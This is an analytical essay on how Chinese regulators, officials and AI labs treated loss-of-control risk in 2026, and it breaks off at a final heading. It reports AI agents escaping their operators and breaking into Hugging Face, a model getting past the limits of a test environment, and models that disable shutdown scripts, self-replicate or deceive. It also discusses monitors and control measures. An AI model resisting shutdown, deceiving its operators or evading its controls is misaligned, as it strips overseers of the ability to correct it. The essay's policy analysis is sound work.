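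OhmyNews describes a much more practical appendix on AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. An operator who retires an agent should cancel its credentials and clear any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses employees. These precautions would make some kinds of escape harder. They would probably help least with an agent that can find a flaw in the system that enforces its permissions, which is roughly what happened in July.

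State media left most of this out when they presented version 3.0 to the public. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from 央广网 (China National Radio), carried comments from two officials at different drafting bodies, neither of whom mentioned AI that resists its operators. One wanted regular testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The other described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

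### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same source reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is a little ambiguous. Some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI systems improving themselves faster and faster, but the warning about human survival is hard to read in a milder sense.

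The article is not a change of policy. It did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. It appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, after which Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting gave few details. The timing may be a coincidence, but it would have suited an editor who wanted to show Americans that Beijing took the subject seriously.

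Five months earlier, *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* had published a much calmer view. In the June 2026 feature *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei argued that AI is a new tool of production, with no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. He described panic about machines replacing humans as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement. His article does not strictly contradict the later warning, because a system without consciousness could still resist being switched off. But the Party's theoretical press published both views in 2026, so the November article looks more like one side of a discussion than the end of it.

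### Duties on developers, and the question of speed

None of the frameworks legally requires developers to find out whether a model resists shutdown before releasing it. The joint guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 come closest to such a requirement. They tell developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from it. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, and say that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

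The Straits Times describes these as requirements, but the instruction to "improve" an ability is vague. A company could meet it with modest changes, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Chinese standards also allow, but do not require, developers to commission outside safety assessments. China's technical document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, is guidance, as the letters GB/Z indicate. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, so a binding duty may come later.

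No official text described here calls for slower development. Version 3.0 names innovation and development as the "first priority" in its opening principles, and treats preventing risk as the starting point and purpose of governance. It calls for regulators to be tolerant towards research and to give new technology room for error in supervised trials. It also describes oversight as "running alongside" the technology, which implies that regulators have to match the pace developers set. Zhong's article rejects refusing to develop AI, and the *Qiushi* article gives its warning without calling for a pause.

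Official media have nevertheless printed the case for slowing down as a scientist's opinion, so officials evidently allow the argument, though they have not adopted it. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi under a neutral title, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence". In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline continued "Better slow than sorry", carried excerpts for foreign readers, apparently from the same conversation. China Daily said that Zeng thought safety should be the top priority, and added that the views did not necessarily represent its own.

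### Whether Chinese and Western concerns are converging

Sheehan argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use anquan to include international concerns, especially existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer cited a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Huawei, to test their models for safety. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" with American developers on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks.

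China Media Project disputed this in 2025, arguing that the same words meant something else in practice. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped draft the CAC's chatbot standard, which includes political priorities. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer had also helped draft it. A body central to the drafting helped produce a set of sample test questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

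The researchers also asked chatbots from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's praised the government's cultural policy and recommended no programmes, while Alibaba's named some programmes and added similar praise.

These answers show that the censorship rules work, but a government can censor chatbots and also worry that agents will escape human control. The overlap between the signatories and the drafters does not prove that the companies meant the same thing by anquan both times, because a firm that wants to sell chatbots in China has to take the political standard seriously whatever else it believes. China Media Project was also writing before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article. A passage about models that disable their own shutdown scripts is not plausibly a disguised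 rule on political speech.

Sheehan has the stronger argument about vocabulary, and the later documents add support for it. But Clark's version claims too much, because two governments can recognise the same danger and rank it very differently. State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay on the six main risks of AI appeared the day before version 3.0. HK01's summary, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, lists political rumours, cyberattacks, leaked secrets and changes in warfare among the six, but not AI that escapes human control. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

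China Media Project's strongest evidence is about enforcement, which has changed little. The frameworks give advice on loss of control, but no test comparable to the CAC's content standard backs it. The argument would change if the CAC began refusing to register models that evade shutdown. Even the frameworks define AI risk more broadly than most Western safety researchers do. In version 3.0, TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI, in the same group as models that refuse to shut down.

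## The argument that the danger lies with whoever is ahead

When Huawei's Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, he was giving a short form of an argument that some engineers at Chinese laboratories also make. It runs roughly like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models.
2. Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones.
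3. Chinese developers have therefore not yet built the dangerous kind of model.
4. Their more urgent task is to reach the American level.

People who make this argument can still believe that humans could lose control of AI. An engineer in Beijing can agree with Zeng Yi about superintelligence and still regard it, for now, as a problem for developers in San Francisco. But step 4 does not follow from the other three. If the strongest models are dangerous and China lacks them, one could equally conclude that China should stay where it is. To conclude that China should speed up, one must also assume either that falling behind has disadvantages of its own or that developers can learn to handle the danger only by encountering it.

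### What Xu said

At Huawei's annual Connect conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, a reporter asked Xu what Huawei thought of American calls to slow AI development. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he answered that American companies might be able to see a type of risk that Chinese ones could not. He said Chinese developers may have to go faster until they "could also feel the risks". He also said that China had to balance driving AI development against managing its risks.

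A Chinese transcript on the news site ifeng has a longer version of Xu's answer. He said that Chinese models are mostly open and outsiders can follow their progress, while perhaps only their makers know how advanced American models are. He added that once Chinese companies reached the point where they felt the risks, they might come to share the Americans' feelings about them. The transcript is also a little firmer than the English version because it omits the "may" from his remark that Chinese companies may need to speed up. Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October, according to the technology site ITHome, so the company apparently did not regret the remark.

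*‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) presents Xu's remark as advice to build faster until the dangers become visible, which sounds reckless. It could also be mainly a prediction that Chinese companies will worry as Americans do once they have similar models. The sentence about sharing the Americans' feelings fits the prediction better, but Xu did recommend speed as well. His company, Huawei, stood to gain if developers went faster, because it was China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment they would need. But Xu said the same day that Huawei already could not make enough to meet demand at home.

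Engineers at some leading Chinese laboratories gave a similar account to the Wall Street Journal that month, in a report republished as Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). They said that they still trailed American laboratories by months or more, and some thought the technology was so immature that any existential threat was distant. The report does not name the engineers or give their number. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development, told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. A laboratory might therefore report no alarming behaviour either because its models are too weak to produce any or because its staff have not looked very hard for it.

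### How large the gap is

Researchers usually express the capability gap in months. They take a score that a Chinese model has just reached and count the time since an American model first reached it. The result depends on the test, and it can remain steady while the difference in ability grows. If the best American models gain one point a month on some index and China is six months behind, the gap is six points. If American progress doubles to two points a month and China stays six months behind, the gap grows to twelve.

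Qian says China has consistently been nowhere close to catching up in general capability, citing the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Chan describes the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and likely to pose many of the same risks. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a country can be consistently second with models nearly as good as the leader's. Its rank matters for judging who is ahead, but the small gap matters more for judging whether terrorists could use a Chinese model to plan an attack.

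All such comparisons leave out models that only their makers can use, so Xu has a fair point that only American companies know how advanced their systems are. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between the two countries' best models will be larger than the gap between their released ones.

### Why the gap persists

The shortage of chips explains much of it. American export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This limits both what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, the leading American designer, and how many substitutes Chinese factories can produce. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, says in Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that developers who turn to domestic chips "can't get the volume".

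Chinese developers also say they are behind. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a summit on advanced AI that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Around that time, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies were putting massive computing power into next-generation research while "we are relatively stretched thin". He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and called even 20% very optimistic. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said the gap might be widening.

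A company with too few chips has to divide them among serving customers, training its next model and trying out ideas that may fail. According to Qian, this gives Chinese researchers less freedom to experiment, which makes it harder for their employers to attract people from American laboratories. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this only helps companies run less efficient chips and doesn't replace the advanced chips and memory they lack.

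*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 considered Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones. Companies still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time. Huawei tries to make up for weaker individual chips by linking thousands of them into one system, and in September it was testing a cluster of 256,000.

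Xu expected large supplies of Huawei's new training system around the end of 2026, and much of Chinese model training to move to it the following year. He thought supply would not catch up with demand worldwide until about 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China. American policy is only partly responsible for the shortage. AI companies everywhere were short of equipment, and in early 2026 Beijing had not yet fully cleared imports of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that Washington had agreed to let China buy. Liu reports that Beijing was weighing its developers' immediate needs against its wish for self-reliance.

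### The race to match Mythos

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026 but restricted access because the model could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Mint reports that Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. A country whose banks and power stations are exposed to someone else's hacking model has a defensive reason to build its own, which it can use to find and repair the same flaws. This is one of the reasons missing from step 4, but it has little to do with loss of control, since Beijing could have had it even if it were certain that Anthropic would always be able to control Mythos.

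In June, Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be a delay of at most eight or nine months from April. The American think tank IAPS estimated February 2027, a delay of about ten months. Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected other companies to build such models within six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027.

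Chinese companies began claiming success much sooner. In June the security company 360 said that its Tulongfeng system was equivalent to Mythos, but no outsider had verified this. NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos* reported security researchers as saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at spotting flaws but trailed American models in many other areas. The security firm Semgrep found, more narrowly, that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, neither of which is Mythos, at detecting one type of flaw.

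Zhipu made a more substantial claim when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The table gives the company's own figures, as reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Nobody had independently verified them at the time.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
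| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

If the figures are right, Zhipu took about four months to catch up at finding flaws. The lag on that skill may be even shorter, because Mythos 5 seems to be newer than the April version. CNA describes Mythos 5 as a variant of Claude Fable 5, which first came out in June.

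Zhipu had not caught up on attacks. Given four extra hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, so the American model's lead grew with the time available. That matters because AI tools were already fairly good at finding bugs before Mythos. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, said on a ChinaTalk podcast that Mythos added the ability to carry out a project of 10, 20 or 50 steps by itself, which a real attack requires. This ability also matters most for loss of control, since an agent that loses track of its task after a few steps is unlikely to evade its operators for long. By this standard, GLM-5.3 was not yet the model Tang had promised, though he still had more than four months to deliver it.

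Zhipu used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and got the improvement from further training on longer and more varied tasks. A company can therefore make a large advance in one dangerous skill without first building a bigger model, so the chip shortage may not give clear warning of when Chinese models become dangerous.

### Being second is not the same as being safe

The most serious fault in the argument is in step 3, the inference that a model is safe because of its position in a ranking. Whether people can keep control of a system depends on what it can do, what they have connected it to and how good their defences are. The existence of a stronger system in another country doesn't change any of these.

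OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If Chinese models trail by four to ten months at this kind of work, as the Mythos example suggests, they would match those agents between November 2026 and May 2027. By then American models would probably have advanced further, so a Chinese engineer could still truthfully say that China was behind. A country that stayed second for ten years could make the same argument every year, even as its models gained each capability that had caused alarm when the leading country's models reached it.

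Step 1 has some merit if it concerns the severity of failures. In the experiments that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, models that tried to obstruct oversight usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A more capable model would presumably succeed more often, so the first disaster is more likely to come from a strong model than a weak one, though models behind the frontier can still cause lesser failures.

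Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the American company Frontier Security, which Thorbecke cites in her Korea Times column. She does not say whether Moonshot had noticed this too. She adds that some Chinese agents have shown the kind of deceptive behaviour that caused alarm about American ones.

The report from Graylin and colleagues suggests why Chinese laboratories might miss such behaviour. Their contacts generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Several also argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because a laboratory with too little computing power will test less thoroughly. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because safety evaluations use chips that could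 otherwise train or run a product. If they are right, a Chinese model may have had less testing than the American model that first reached the same level of ability. Xu's proposal to speed up until developers feel the risks would work badly in a laboratory that cut back on the tests that would reveal them.

Widespread use can also increase the risk from less capable models. Thorbecke notes that Chinese companies are putting far more resources into agents, and that even people with no technical background tried them during a brief craze for the agent software OpenClaw. Huawei expects as many as 900 billion active agents worldwide by 2035. A fault that rarely causes harm in one agent will cause harm fairly often across a very large number of them, though most of those failures would be small enough for people to correct.

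### Models that nobody can take back

Anthropic could limit Mythos to 12 partner organisations and about 40 others while they repaired their software. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights cannot limit who uses it, and users can remove the safeguards or combine the model with other tools. The first publicly available model with a dangerous skill may therefore come from the country in second place. For misuse, who releases that model probably matters more than which laboratory has the strongest model on its own computers.

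Zhipu said it would publish GLM-5.3 about two weeks after the announcement, once it had completed security assessments, and would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. A researcher at Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). This gives some support to Xu's prediction, because a Chinese company became more cautious when its model approached the level that had worried Americans. But two weeks is a short delay, and the precautions were mainly against hackers, so they are little evidence of whether Zhipu expected its model to escape anyone's control.

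Zhipu also defends openness on safety grounds. It argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain public software need good defensive tools, and that a few American companies should not control those tools. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack, which lends the argument some support.

### Learning from the leader's accidents

A defender of the argument can reply that the leader meets each danger first, so the follower can study what went wrong before building a similar system. This is a better reason for calm than the claim that Chinese models are too weak to be dangerous, because it means Chinese developers can use the months they are behind to prepare.

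Matt Sheehan expects Chinese regulators to use the time in this way. On the ChinaTalk podcast, he predicted that if a Chinese equivalent of Mythos suddenly appeared, they would stage its release as Anthropic did. The government and operators of critical infrastructure would get the model first, then selected companies, then the public. Sheehan thought the CAC would simply add hacking tests to the content tests it already requires before a public release. The CAC had just made the company MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code.

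Kevin Xu agreed that some delay was likely, but was less sure that China would copy the American example. In July, three of ChinaTalk's writers put the chance of a staged release at between 45% and 65%, and the chance that Beijing would allow the model's release with minimal intervention at between 20% and 45%. A fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. The writers made these informed guesses before GLM-5.3 appeared.

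There is better evidence that Chinese institutions at least read about American accidents. TC260's September 2026 framework included a case that matches the Hugging Face attack of two months earlier. A competent regulator can also copy a staged release or add a test for malicious code in a few months. In 2023, when China was writing its first rules for generative AI, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the details.

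Being a few months behind would help much less with the central technical problem, because American companies have not worked out how to make a very capable agent reliably accept correction, so a follower has no finished method to copy. A follower also learns only about the accidents that the leader notices and discloses. OpenAI promised in September to report unexpected behaviour by its models regularly, but Xu's own premise was that outsiders can't tell how advanced the American systems are. A follower would also have little time to learn from an accident that people could not reverse. If an American company permanently lost control of a system with access to the internet, Chinese networks would be exposed to it too, and China would have weaker models to defend them.

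## How competition between laboratories directs effort to capability

A Chinese company that believed its next model might be dangerous would still risk falling behind its rivals by acting on that belief. Safety tests take chips and weeks that rivals would spend on a more capable model, and customers and investors notice a more capable model much sooner than a safer one. This can happen even if everyone at the company cares about loss of control. American companies race too, so competition can explain a difference between the countries only if Chinese laboratories feel the pressure more strongly or have less to counteract it.

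### Why companies release models quickly

Many companies in China train large general-purpose models. According to Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, even the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi do so, whereas similar American firms would buy the service. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the piece and builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, estimated in November 2025 that many Chinese companies had taken only about six months to roughly match the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). If newcomers can still do this, a company that spends three extra months testing a finished model gives them half the time they need to catch up.

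Prices are also low. DeepSeek set off a price war in 2024 by charging very little for access to its models, and open weights keep prices down because any cloud company can run a published model and sell access to it. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little inside China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Dependence on foreign customers varies a lot, though. In 2025 MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue abroad and Zhipu 9.8%, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026).

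Publishing a strong model is a cheap way for a start-up to get foreign customers' attention. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* quotes a Moonshot researcher as saying that without open source "no-one knows who we are". Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims. The head of one laboratory told visitors, in front of his own researchers, that anyone who thinks a model is good should release it and prove it, according to Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood April 26 May 4 2026* (2026). But some companies prefer to sell access to models above a trillion parameters, which hardly anyone can run at home, and ByteDance keeps its best models closed.

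Investors reward success quickly. Moonshot's valuation rose fourfold in under three months after its K2.5 model brought rapid revenue growth, and by March 2026 the company was raising $1 billion at an $18 billion valuation, according to a 36kr report summarised in ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). A high score on a coding benchmark helps raise such money, but proof that an agent accepts being switched off probably doesn't unless a large customer or a regulator asks for it.

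The prospect of stricter rules may make companies move faster. One person told Lingua Sinica that the CAC was leaving the industry fairly free to develop, and the writer had the impression that each company was doing as much as it could before officials intervened.

DeepSeek doesn't fit this account very well. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned, without a conventional business model, and valued for its standing as a national champion. It presumably has less need than Moonshot to impress customers every few months. If DeepSeek also does little on safety, commercial pressure can't be the whole reason.

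### How laboratories divide their chips and staff

Kevin Xu reports in Interconnected that some Chinese laboratories use 60% of their chips for research experiments, 20% for pre-training and 20% for post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Other laboratories told Xu that they use about half their chips for research.

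Neither split lists safety separately. Safety work could fall under research or post-training, so the figures don't show that it gets nothing, but they do show what it competes with. An engineer who wants 200 chips to study deception has to take them from colleagues who are already short of chips and are trying to make the next model cheaper or more capable. One set of researchers was astonished when Xu's group told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

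Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and said the company's shortage of computing power left little reason to study the dangers of superintelligence, according to Lingua Sinica. The shortage is a reasonable excuse for not training many experimental models to see how dangerous goals arise, but a weaker one for not testing a finished model, since testing usually takes far less computing power than training.

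Wu and colleagues examined job postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba, and found that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot hire mostly to improve language models or build products on them. Their breakdown of hiring areas includes coding, companionship and robotics but has no category for safety, so it doesn't show how many people the companies want for that work. The Chinese firms asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at leading American firms. Many core researchers in China are doctoral students on internships of a year or two. They are often very able, but a 25-year-old intern is in a weak position to tell the head of a laboratory to delay a release.

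Published budgets would be better evidence, but no Chinese laboratory is known to have said what share of its chips goes to safety. American promises to devote computing power to safety have not been very reliable. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

### What visitors saw in 2026

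Lambert, Xu and Lingua Sinica's author visited most of China's leading AI companies in late April and early May 2026, in a group of American and British writers and researchers. They usually met only a few people at each company, and their hosts wanted to make a good impression. One person they met told The Beijing News that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

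The laboratories measured themselves against American companies. Many developers used Anthropic's Claude to write code, although it is not officially available in China. One researcher relied on Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis to judge new models because, he said, Chinese benchmarks were unreliable. These evaluations let a Chinese company see quickly where it trails, but because they mostly measure capability, they will push its staff to concentrate on improving it.

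Some safety practice reaches China by the same route. A developer who trained agents told the group that the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and borrowed from METR, the American organisation that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Lingua Sinica, such teams had been working on agents for months before the CAC issued its guidance. These engineers were dealing with a form of control problem while colleagues elsewhere were calling research on superintelligence a waste of scarce chips. They worried about the agent that competition was pushing them to release soon.

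Lambert got the impression that Chinese researchers see their role as building the best model. When he asked about AI's economic effects, long-term social risks or how models should behave, he found that far fewer of them had developed opinions or wanted to influence the outcome than researchers in America. Some seemed to see the questions as a category error. He thought this focus and a willingness to do unglamorous work helped the laboratories catch up.

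He first attributed the reticence to humility. A correction dated 7 May attributes it more to upbringing and education in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, agreed that the researchers were reticent but rejected temperament as the cause. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang argues that the Chinese state decides what the technology is for and leaves companies to build it, so researchers learn which questions to leave to the state. They also learn what not to say in front of foreigners who may write it down. When asked about AGI, many gave the same modest reply, that they wanted AI to replace them.

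Interconnected offers a similar explanation. The researchers Kevin Xu met all thought AI should not do bad things but expected their government to ensure this. An American researcher can lobby lawmakers or go on a podcast, while a junior Chinese researcher has no comparable way to affect policy, so it may make sense for them to spend that time on the model.

A commenter on Lambert's article, who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he visited, objected for other reasons, writing that the rivalry between the companies was real and that people had not wanted to show it to a visitor. The commenter agreed that the engineering culture was strong but considered it a weakness for anyone hoping to build superintelligence, which needs people mature enough to take responsibility for it. The commenter added that, in practice, a pure engineering mindset and power often overwhelmed these broader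 concerns.

Wang and Xu's explanation seems better, mainly because it also accounts for why professors with official standing, such as Zeng Yi, speak much more freely than junior staff. If Wang and Xu are right, the visitors' evidence is weaker than it looks, since a foreigner can't tell researchers who have no opinion from those who stay quiet because speaking is pointless or unwise.

### Liu Shengyu's post

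On 14 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, published a long, philosophical personal essay on WeChat titled "I have to bury my talent in yesterday". Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on a chip, and had written the main one for DeepSeek's V4.1. The essay reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and had more than 100,000 readers on WeChat. *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, a news report by 龙, contains the full text.

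Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year. He saw that his own work was bringing this forward, because better kernels speed up training and so help models improve sooner. He carried on partly because he loved the work, which he compared to playing a game. More importantly, even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies would still advance and his craft would disappear. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in ChinaTalk's translation.

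Liu's reasoning is sound for his own job, since one engineer who stops will not save the craft of writing kernels. It is less convincing for an entire laboratory. DeepSeek publishes its models, so its progress probably speeds up some of the rivals whose speed he gives as his reason to continue. If engineers at every company reason as he does, they will all continue even if most would prefer that everyone slow down. An agreement could change that, but no individual can make one.

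When Wang wrote that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all", Wang meant the contest between China and the United States, whereas Liu meant a race between companies. Almost every team Wang met admitted to being scared of Doubao, ByteDance's model. A laboratory could ignore the national contest and still hurry to keep up with a competitor in the same city.

Liu's essay barely mentions loss of control. He wonders whether AI will be able to improve itself within a few years, but he does not discuss systems that escape their operators. He worries about his craft, about students who never learn to engineer well, and about a few companies keeping the best AI for themselves. He named Anthropic as the company he least wanted in that position, and ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) led with that. The next day Liu complained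 that readers had missed the point. He had meant to say goodbye to the years when he wrote his code by hand, not to voice fear of unemployment or set DeepSeek against Anthropic.

Liu's essay is one person's account, and he may be unusually reflective. But it shows that a DeepSeek employee could publish his doubts about where the work was leading. ChinaTalk reported that, as of 18 September, the company had neither publicly supported him nor asked him to take the essay down.

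### What the laboratories have published on safety

Zhipu and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks specifying which severe risks they considered intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. The Chinese signatories never published theirs, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast account of a two-week visit in July 2026.

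The host, Nathan Labenz, calls this a real failure. His best guess is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they published their own. That fits what Kevin Xu heard from researchers. But the companies chose to sign, and a framework for a company's own models need not compete with national standards. Zhipu could have written a framework that deferred to the government on thresholds and still described its tests.

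The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the domestic pledge of December 2024, as China Daily notes. DeepSeek signed it but did not join the renewal in 2025. That doesn't prove DeepSeek tests its models less, but outsiders have one fewer promise to hold it to.

Labenz says that Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, reviewed ten major Chinese companies for its July 2026 report and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not for every release. His impression was that established companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent did more than the start-ups, perhaps because they had more money or more to lose if they angered the government. The start-ups were mostly racing to catch up. This is roughly what the commercial explanation predicts, though Labenz did not go through the companies one by one.

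The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution under less pressure to sell a product. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further until the danger is under control. The laboratory then tested recent models for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception. So Chinese scientists have written and tested thresholds for loss of control, but the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

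### Ratings, and the comparison with American laboratories

Independent ratings put the two leading American companies ahead on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six categories, with OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment. DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral all failed, and Mistral came last. The institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. Its grades partly reward transparency, so a company that tests its models but keeps the results private will look worse than it is.

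Tests of the models themselves give a similar order. Concordia AI runs a public website that compares capability and safety scores for 47 frontier models, including scores for loss-of-control risks. Safety tends to keep up with or exceed capability in closed models, which are mostly American, and to fall behind it in open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to trick into harmful answers, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

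Chinese services are sometimes safer than these scores suggest, because a company may run a separate monitor that cuts off a model's answers. Concordia tests models through the company's own service where it can, so its scores reflect some of this protection. But anyone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the monitor, and it would probably do little to stop an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

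Labenz argues that most of the reported difference between the US and China would disappear if one left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, so his favorable view of the company deserves some caution, but the Future of Life Institute's grades support his argument. xAI, an American company, fails alongside DeepSeek, which suggests that Chinese culture or politics is not the main cause of weak safety work.

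Trailing the leaders may affect a laboratory's testing more than being Chinese does. Labenz compares the Chinese start-ups with Meta a few years ago, when it published its Llama models about a year behind the leaders. Meta could reason that OpenAI had already released something equally capable and nothing terrible had happened. Any company in that position sees less reason to pay for its own tests.

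The laboratories also differ in resources. Interconnected reports an estimate from another member of the group that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. OpenAI can therefore run a large safety programme with a small share of its chips, while the same programme would take more of Moonshot's chips than it could easily spare. But xAI has far more computing power than Moonshot and still failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, so having enough chips for safety work does not ensure that a company does it.

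The leading American companies have also published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These policies are now less firm. Anthropic has dropped its strictest commitments, which tied specific precautions to specific levels of danger, and Labenz cites this as a counterpart to the broken Seoul promises. Outsiders can at least see that Anthropic's policy has changed, because they can compare it with the earlier published version.

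The views that staff express may affect laboratories' budgets. Many American researchers worry about AI's dangers and say so on podcasts, on social media or to lawmakers, and some of them help decide how their company uses its chips. The young Chinese researchers Kevin Xu met mostly left such matters to the government, so fewer people in their laboratories would probably defend a proposal to spend scarce chips on safety. But senior managers at one large Chinese technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks, and said an AI agent sent them a daily report on the American safety debate. Labenz had agreed not to name the company, so readers cannot check whether its spending reflects that concern.

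## Beliefs about when advanced AI arrives and how fast it improves itself

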